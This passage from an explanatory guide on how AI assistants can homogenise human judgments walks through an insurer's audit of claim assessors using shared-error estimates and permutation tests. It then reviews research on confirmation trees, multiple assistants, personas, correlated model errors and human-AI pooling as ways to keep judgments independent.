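The formula goes slightly wrong if some assessors are consistently more generous than others. Their generosity adds to the disagreement within every claim, but it doesn't make the case averages vary. If a quarter of the 144 came from differences in generosity, the formula would give 31.5 instead of 36. A safer method is to calculate the covariance of each pair's errors and average over the group's 28 pairs. If e and f are two assessors' errors on a claim, and E and F are their average errors over the forty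 claims, then:

covariance = Σ(e − E)(f − F) / 39

Subtracting each person's average error removes any constant generosity, and individual errors contribute nothing on average because they are unrelated between people. (Either method can produce a negative number by chance when the true shared error is small.)

Fortuna and Bertalanič note that shared knowledge, features of the questions and mistakes in the answer key could all produce shared error, even without an assistant. The 36 in the comparison group presumably includes the effects of all three, so the evidence about the assistant is the difference between the groups.

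The analyst uses the log to help explain that difference. For each claim, they subtract the comparison group's average estimate from the assisted group's. If the result tends to be positive where the assistant's suggestion was too high and negative where it was too low, the extra shared error probably came from the suggestions.

The insurer can also check the size of the assistant's own errors. If every assessor moved a fifth of the way toward the same suggested figure, spread would fall by exactly one fifth. For that shift to raise the shared variance to 64, the assistant's typical error would have to be 32% if its errors were unrelated to the ones assessors already shared, or 16% if they matched perfectly. Either way, the assistant would be less accurate than the assessors, but their individual estimates would still improve, because the shift would shrink their own errors by a fifth and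 add only a fifth of the assistant's. If the assistant was far more accurate than that on the forty claims, the insurer would need another explanation for the rise in shared variance.

### Reshuffling the assessors

The two groups had nearly the same spread at baseline, before the lottery, so the eight assisted assessors were probably not more alike to begin with. The analyst still has to work out how often chance alone would produce the difference in spread seen afterward.

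If access had changed nobody's estimates, every assessor would have given the same forty figures in either group. The analyst can therefore reassign the group labels among the assessors and recalculate the difference between the groups. A computer can do this for all 12,870 ways to divide sixteen people into two groups of eight. The p-value is the fraction of these divisions that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

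Reshuffling has to move people between groups rather than individual pairs, because pairs that share a person aren't independent. Researchers who compare how similarly people's brains respond to a film face the same problem. *Untangling the Relatedness among Correlations, Part III* (Chen, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) reports that several common tests in that field produced far too many false positives, while reshuffling people between two groups kept false positives at the intended rate.

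Suppose the reshuffling gives these results:

| Measure | Divisions with a difference at least as large | p |
|---|---|---|
| Within-case standard deviation | 38 of 12,870 | 0.003 |
| Shared error | 772 of 12,870 | 0.06 |
| Squared error of one assessor | 2,574 of 12,870 | 0.20 |

An audit of this size could easily produce p-values like these if the true effects matched the results. The narrowing is clear. The rise in shared error is likely but uncertain, and the improvement in individual accuracy could easily be luck.

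The test is exact only for the hypothesis that access changed nothing for anyone. An assistant might bring some assessors together and push others apart, leaving the average spread unchanged. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) reports that some reshuffling tests produce too many false alarms about average effects, even in large experiments. Sudijono, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *On the Validity of Fisher Randomization Tests under the Weak Null*, proved that the simple test remains valid for the average effect on yes-or-no outcomes in groups of equal size. Their proof assumes a single yes-or-no outcome for each person, so it doesn't cover the spread of cost estimates, or even the share of forty claims that each assessor approves.

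*Randomization Inference* (2024) describes a partial remedy, dividing the difference by its standard error before reshuffling. The test is then accurate for average effects in large samples and still exact for the hypothesis of no effect on anyone. Sixteen assessors are not a large sample, so the insurer shouldn't give much weight to the difference between a p-value of 0.04 and one of 0.06.

### False alarms and inconclusive results

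If the insurer tested five measures in each of two rounds and the assistant had no effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 40%, assuming the tests were independent. The plan therefore names one main measure and one main round. The analyst should also repeat the calculation sixteen times, leaving out a different assessor each time. If the narrowing disappears when one erratic assessor is left out of the comparison group, the original result reflects that person's judgments rather than an effect of the assistant.

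By a standard approximation, the data are compatible with a fall in spread of 10% to 29%. Shared error is much harder to estimate precisely, because each claim supplies only one case average per group. When each group is analyzed separately, the plausible range for the variance of shared error is about 18 to 71 without the assistant and about 39 to 113 with it. The difference is probably more certain than these overlapping ranges suggest, since both groups judged the same claims, but forty claims are still few. Adding claims would improve this estimate more than adding assessors would, whereas estimates of spread usually benefit more from additional assessors. The analyst could pool the three-month and six-month rounds to get eighty claims, if the plan allowed for it in advance.

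Suppose spread had fallen by only 8%, with a plausible range from a fall of 18% to a rise of 3%. The insurer couldn't report that the assistant leaves judgments as varied as before, because the range includes a fall of 18%, which would matter. It should report the range and the smallest fall the audit could reliably have detected, which was about 15% at best. Spiro did this for forecasts, stating that the study could reliably detect an influence only if it was nearly three times as large as the estimate.

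### Reading combinations of results

The insurer might have found other combinations of spread and shared error. The table below uses the same two values for each variance, so readers can compare every row with the unassisted group, which had an individual error of 13.4, an eight-person error of 7.3 and an effective number of 3.3.

| Result | Error of one assessor | Error of the average of eight | Effective number | What it suggests |
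|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread down, shared error unchanged | 11.3 | 6.9 | 2.7 | Assessors have lost noise. Keep the assistant, and check that nobody has stopped raising rare but important points. |
| Spread down, shared error up | 12.5 | 8.7 | 2.1 | Assessors are probably leaning on the same source. The right decision depends on how many people judge each claim. |
| No change in spread, shared error up | 14.4 | 9.1 | 2.5 | Everyone has moved together on the same claims. Look for a common cause, such as the assistant or a template. |
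| Only wording more alike | 13.4 | 7.3 | 3.3 | The assistant has changed how assessors write. Compare the reasons they give before concluding that nothing else changed. |

The effective number is a poor guide by itself. It falls to 2.7 in the first row, where every estimate improved, and to 2.5 in the third, where every estimate got worse. It can also rise when the team's average gets worse. If careless work doubled the individual variance to 288 and left the shared variance at 36, the effective number would rise from 3.3 to 4.5, while the typical error of the eight-person average would rise from 7.3 to 8.5. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore credit a change with reducing shared error only if the shared variance falls and the team's estimate improves.

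The effective number also depends on which kind of error the analyst measures. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared a panel of 32 AI judges with human answers to questions about how sentences relate to each other. On one set of questions, the panel was equivalent to 2.3 people when measured by how closely it matched the spread of human answers, but 4.2 when measured by how varied its errors were. An insurer that reports an effective number should say how it calculated the number and use the same method every time.

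### When one assessor decides

Most insurers don't have eight people assess the same claim. If one assessor normally decides each claim, the relevant figure is the typical error of one assessor, which fell from 13.4 to 12.5 with the assistant. The estimates also depend less on which assessor handles the claim. On these results, the insurer should keep the assistant for ordinary claims, although the gain in accuracy (p = 0.20) still needs confirmation.

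The advantage disappears as soon as a second assessor joins:

| Assessors averaged | Typical error without the assistant | Typical error with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| 8 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| No limit | 6.0 | 8.0 |

If the insurer sends its largest claims to three assessors and averages their figures, it should have them record an estimate for each of those claims before they open the assistant. Two unassisted assessors are also more accurate than two assisted ones, but only by a tenth of a point, which is too small a difference for an audit of this size to confirm.

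Even where one assessor decides each claim, the insurer should check which types of claim the shared error affects. If the assistant's estimates are too low on some claims and too high on others, with no pattern, the errors will mostly cancel in the company's total costs. But if it underestimates nearly all water damage, a wet winter could leave the insurer with too little money set aside. The analyst can look for such a pattern by sorting the forty case averages by type of claim. There may be only six or so water claims in the set, so a pattern among them would just be a reason to pull more of those files.

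## Ways of using assistants that keep judgments independent

When several people judge the same case, the simplest way to keep their judgments independent is to have each person record a judgment before opening the assistant. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes software for accountants that hides an AI's output until they have logged a conclusion, the main evidence for it and how confident they are. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or make them cling to a mistaken first answer.

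The organization also has to keep the judgments people made before seeing the assistant's answer, and combine those. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists who had already made their own estimates still moved about halfway to the AI's figure, and anchored on it more strongly under time pressure. If everyone on a panel moved halfway, the average of their revised estimates would contain half of the assistant's error.

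### The hybrid confirmation tree

For yes-or-no decisions, people don't need to see the AI's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose that one person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer is used. If they disagree, a second person decides.

Suppose each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are unrelated. The tree is then right with probability:

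ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

The terms cover cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the AI is wrong, and where only the first person is wrong. For people who are right 70% of the time, this gives:

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Majority of three people | Confirmation tree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 74% |
| 80% | 78% | 83% |
| 90% | 78% | 87% |

Here the tree beats both the AI and the three-person vote only if the AI is between 70% and 84% accurate. A more accurate AI would do better alone. If people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, this range shrinks and can disappear. On six existing data sets, Berger and colleagues found that the tree was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a three-person vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

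Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which an AI advises a person who then decides. They used more than 41,000 judgments from ten data sets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They used the answers of people who had judged without advice to calculate what the tree would have decided. The tree was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than people with an AI adviser (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), and at least slightly better in every data set.

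The tree did better mainly because people underused good advice. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. In five of the original studies, the people who received advice had already judged the same cases without it, so the tree's advantage there came from having someone new settle the disagreement, not from having people judge first.

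When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than people with an AI adviser and 17.2 points less accurate than people alone. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the tree's gains in those cases outweighed these losses. The tree keeps people's judgments independent but gives the same AI a vote on every case. Suppose an AI wrongly rejects an applicant at every branch of a company, and recruiters are right 70% of the time. A branch that used the tree would correct the mistake 49% of the time, compared with 70% for one recruiter alone and 78% for three recruiters voting. A company that mainly wants to avoid repeating one mistake everywhere should probably prefer a vote among three recruiters.

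The main drawback is that the tree requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set. The choice of that person matters. When the first person came from the weakest third, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points if the second person came from the strongest third, but did one point worse than AI advice if both were weak. Working alone first also takes time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), having an assistant from the start helped people write better essays when they were short of time, but could hurt when they had time to think.

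An organization that adopts the tree should include some past cases on which the AI was wrong, and count how often the second person overrules it. The published results can't show how often that would happen, because they come from recombining old data. In real use, the second person would know there had been a disagreement and might guess which side the AI took. Sending that person some undisputed cases too would hide which ones were disputed. The organization should also compare the spread of people's first judgments with that of a group without the assistant, in case the AI has influenced those judgments anyway.

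### More than one assistant

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius et al., 2026) tested whether two specialized assistants narrow people's ideas less than one general assistant does. Participants wrote two short essays alone, with one assistant, or with two assistants in different roles. For an argumentative essay, one of the two raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence. The researchers then extracted each essay's main points and measured how similar the points' embeddings were.

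The average similarity was 0.735 for people working alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with the pair. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the difference between one assistant and the pair was not (p = 0.065). All the differences are small, and only 247 of the 419 people recruited produced usable essays. The assistants in the pair differed in both model and role, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. But the researchers had randomly given people in the single-assistant group either ChatGPT or Claude, and that group's ideas still converged, so dividing staff between two vendors may not be enough to keep their judgments independent.

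People with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused. One wrote that suggestions popping up from both made them less sure of their direction. Essay quality improved by similar amounts with one assistant and with two, but GPT-5.2 scored the essays and had also helped write many of them.

In the mathematics experiment, Kumar and colleagues measured how well people solved problems alone after getting help on similar ones. People who had received no help got about 42% of answers right, compared with 59% for those who had worked with an AI tutor and 65% for those who had worked with the tutor and two AI "peers" designed to make typical mistakes. The tutor clearly helped, but the benefit of adding the peers is uncertain, because the last two figures don't differ significantly (p = 0.31) and only 315 of 614 recruits passed the checks on attention and authenticity. The experiment didn't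 measure whether people's methods became more alike, but an organization could use the same kind of unaided test to check whether its staff can still judge a case without the assistant.

Showing everyone the same panel of advisers can add pressure to conform. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 260 people make 50 predictions each, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AI advisers. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right exactly 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. People made better decisions with three advisers than with one in two of the three tasks. When predicting incomes, for example, they were right 73.7% of the time with three and 70.6% with one. Five advisers did not significantly improve on one in any task.

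People gave in to unanimous panels much more often than to divided ones. In the income task with three advisers, people whose first answer was right kept it 60% of the time when two advisers wrongly disagreed with them, but only 21% of the time when all three did. In panels of five, a single dissenter made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer in two of the three tasks. A three-to-two split seemed to confuse people, and their decisions were no more accurate than before they saw the advice.

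If a whole department saw the same panel of advisers, and the panel was unanimous but mistaken, most of the people who had been right could switch to the same wrong answer. Giving different people different advisers should be safer, and an organization can do this cheaply by assigning one model several personas. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* extended Doshi and Hauser's story experiment with varied personas and concluded that their ideas can preserve the variety of people's stories.

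Other results on personas and prompts conflict. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that ordinary personas raised the diversity of a model's ideas to human levels. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* tried several prompting strategies and found that people without AI still had the most varied ideas. An organization should therefore test its own personas, by counting the distinct ideas they produce, before relying on them.

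### Why switching vendors may help little

Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the errors in two answers correlated at 0.91 when both came from the same small language model, and at 0.59 when they came from different models. If people move toward whatever figure their assistant suggests, and the assistants are equally accurate, the variance of the error people share is proportional to this correlation. Dividing a large staff evenly between two vendors leaves half of all pairs of colleagues using the same one, so the average correlation drops only to 0.75 and the variance of the shared error falls by about a sixth. If every colleague used a different model, that variance would fall by only about a third.

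Asking several models and taking a vote runs into the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. (Some of the shortfall presumably comes from giving weaker models an equal vote.)

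An organization cannot tell from a vendor's name which models make different mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the judge than one from the same family. Replacing the judge with the set-up whose errors least resembled the judge's helped most, by 10.0 percentage points. The set-up with the most similar errors helped least, by 3.0 points. That comparison covers only six set-ups, but it suggests that before paying for a second assistant, an organization can usefully run it on past cases with known answers and correlate its errors with the first assistant's.

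### Pooling people and models

If models make similar mistakes, adding people to a pool of judges may help more than adding models. Abels and Lenaerts tested this with news headlines. Researchers had altered some real headlines by swapping the groups they mentioned, such as men and women. People and 18 language models rated how likely each headline was to be real. The average Q-statistic, which is higher when two judges tend to get the same headlines wrong, was 0.39 among people, 0.86 among models and 0.55 in mixed groups.

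People were right only 55% of the time individually, and the average model 61%. The accuracy of groups of eight depended heavily on how the researchers combined their answers:

| Method | People only | Models only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, random models | 61% | 65% | 64% |
| Plain average, models with the best benchmark scores | 61% | 65% | 68% |
| Weights learned for each topic, models with the best benchmark scores | 75% | 75% | 81% |

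With randomly chosen models and a plain average, mixed groups did no better than models alone. Most of the improvement came from learning whom to trust on each topic. The best single model, GPT-4o, was right 72% of the time, more often than any plain average in the table.

Mixing people and models also did little by itself to reduce a bias they shared. Both tended to find good news more believable when it was about white people than about African Americans. For genuine headlines, the gap was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the plain average of the best models, and 0.23 after adding people. Learned weights reduced the mixed group's gap to 0.04. These results come from one data set and models that have since been replaced, so the exact figures won't apply to other data or newer models. But an organization that wants to copy the best method will need past cases with known answers and a record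 of how each person judged them without AI.

People who are much less accurate than the AI may add very little. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were about 25 percentage points less accurate than the AI across all 952 questions, and the best way of combining their judgments with the AI's improved on the AI alone by only 0.3 points. Combining did help on the 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone* (Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior) describes a study in which weighting judgments by confidence did better than either people or the AI alone, even on tasks where the AI was already better. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* (Science of Intelligence) describes a similar benefit for doctors, whose mistakes differed from the AI's. People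 may therefore contribute most when they are confident and the AI is unsure.

An organization should test any pool on cases it didn't use to set the weights, and compare the pool's performance with that of its best single member. A pool can easily beat the average employee and still do worse than the model the organization already has.

### Where people contribute to a chain of work

Organizations increasingly produce documents in several steps, with a person doing one and AI doing the rest. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested which step a person should do to keep the results varied. Each story went through planning, drafting and two rounds of review and revision, and GPT-4 Turbo did every step that a person didn't. They measured diversity as 1 minus a story's average similarity to others written from the same prompt.

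| What people did | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.53 |
| Revised the text | 0.40 |
| Wrote the plan | 0.36 |
| Wrote the first draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewed the text | 0.21 |
| Nothing | 0.19 |

Adding human reviewers did not produce significantly more variety than using AI alone. The reviewers could only comment, and the AI reviser often made little use of their comments. Employees who check an assistant's draft can usually rewrite it, so their role is closer to the reviser's. Those who only approve the draft or leave notes are in the reviewer's position.

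Li and colleagues favour having people plan the stories because this increased variety while keeping creativity near the AI's level. Independent raters gave the all-AI stories 5.1 out of 7 for creativity and the all-human stories 4.4. Stories revised by people averaged 4.5, the lowest of the arrangements that mixed people and AI, though the differences in creativity among those arrangements were not statistically significant. People also revised each story twice but planned it only once, so revising had more chances to add variety. The researchers tried to make the all-AI stories more varied with personas and more random word choice, but those stories remained less varied than the all-human ones.

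*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) supports having people come up with the ideas themselves. Writers who received ideas from an AI produced the metaphors that were most alike, while those who had AI refine their own ideas produced metaphors about as varied as those of unaided writers.

Committee members could work the same way by listing their objections to a proposal before an assistant turns the list into a review, though results for stories and metaphors may not carry over to verdicts. They would lose the convenience of starting from a draft. Someone should compare the lists with the finished reviews, because AI editing can drop or alter a point. In the writing study, the diversity of the stories that people had planned fell by 0.04 as the AI revised them.

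### Matching the remedy to the narrowing

| What has narrowed | Remedy | Main cost | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, estimates or verdicts | Have people judge before seeing advice, and combine those first judgments | Time, and a second person if the organization uses the tree | Spread and shared error of the first judgments |
| Ideas or objections | Have people supply the ideas, or give different people different assistants | Slower starts, and some confusion if each person has several assistants | Effective number of ideas across the group |
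| Errors, because several AI systems make the same ones | Add unaided people, or a model whose errors differ | Staff time and past cases with known answers | Error correlation, and accuracy compared with the best single member |
| Wording only | Usually none | None | Number of ideas before and after editing |

An organization doesn't need any of these remedies if the variation it lost was noise. Suppose ten payroll clerks used to interpret the same written leave policy slightly differently, and an assistant now leads them all to the same interpretation. If that interpretation is right, employees benefit because their leave no longer depends on which clerk they ask. The assistant could still misread the policy for everyone, but a manager can guard against that by checking a few of its answers against the policy each month, which takes much less work than having several clerks work out every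 request independently.

An assistant may remove both noise and useful disagreement from a committee's judgments. If members differ less in how generously they score overall but still disagree as much about how the proposals rank, the committee has probably lost only noise. If their rankings have converged too, someone should read their reasons to find out which objections have disappeared.
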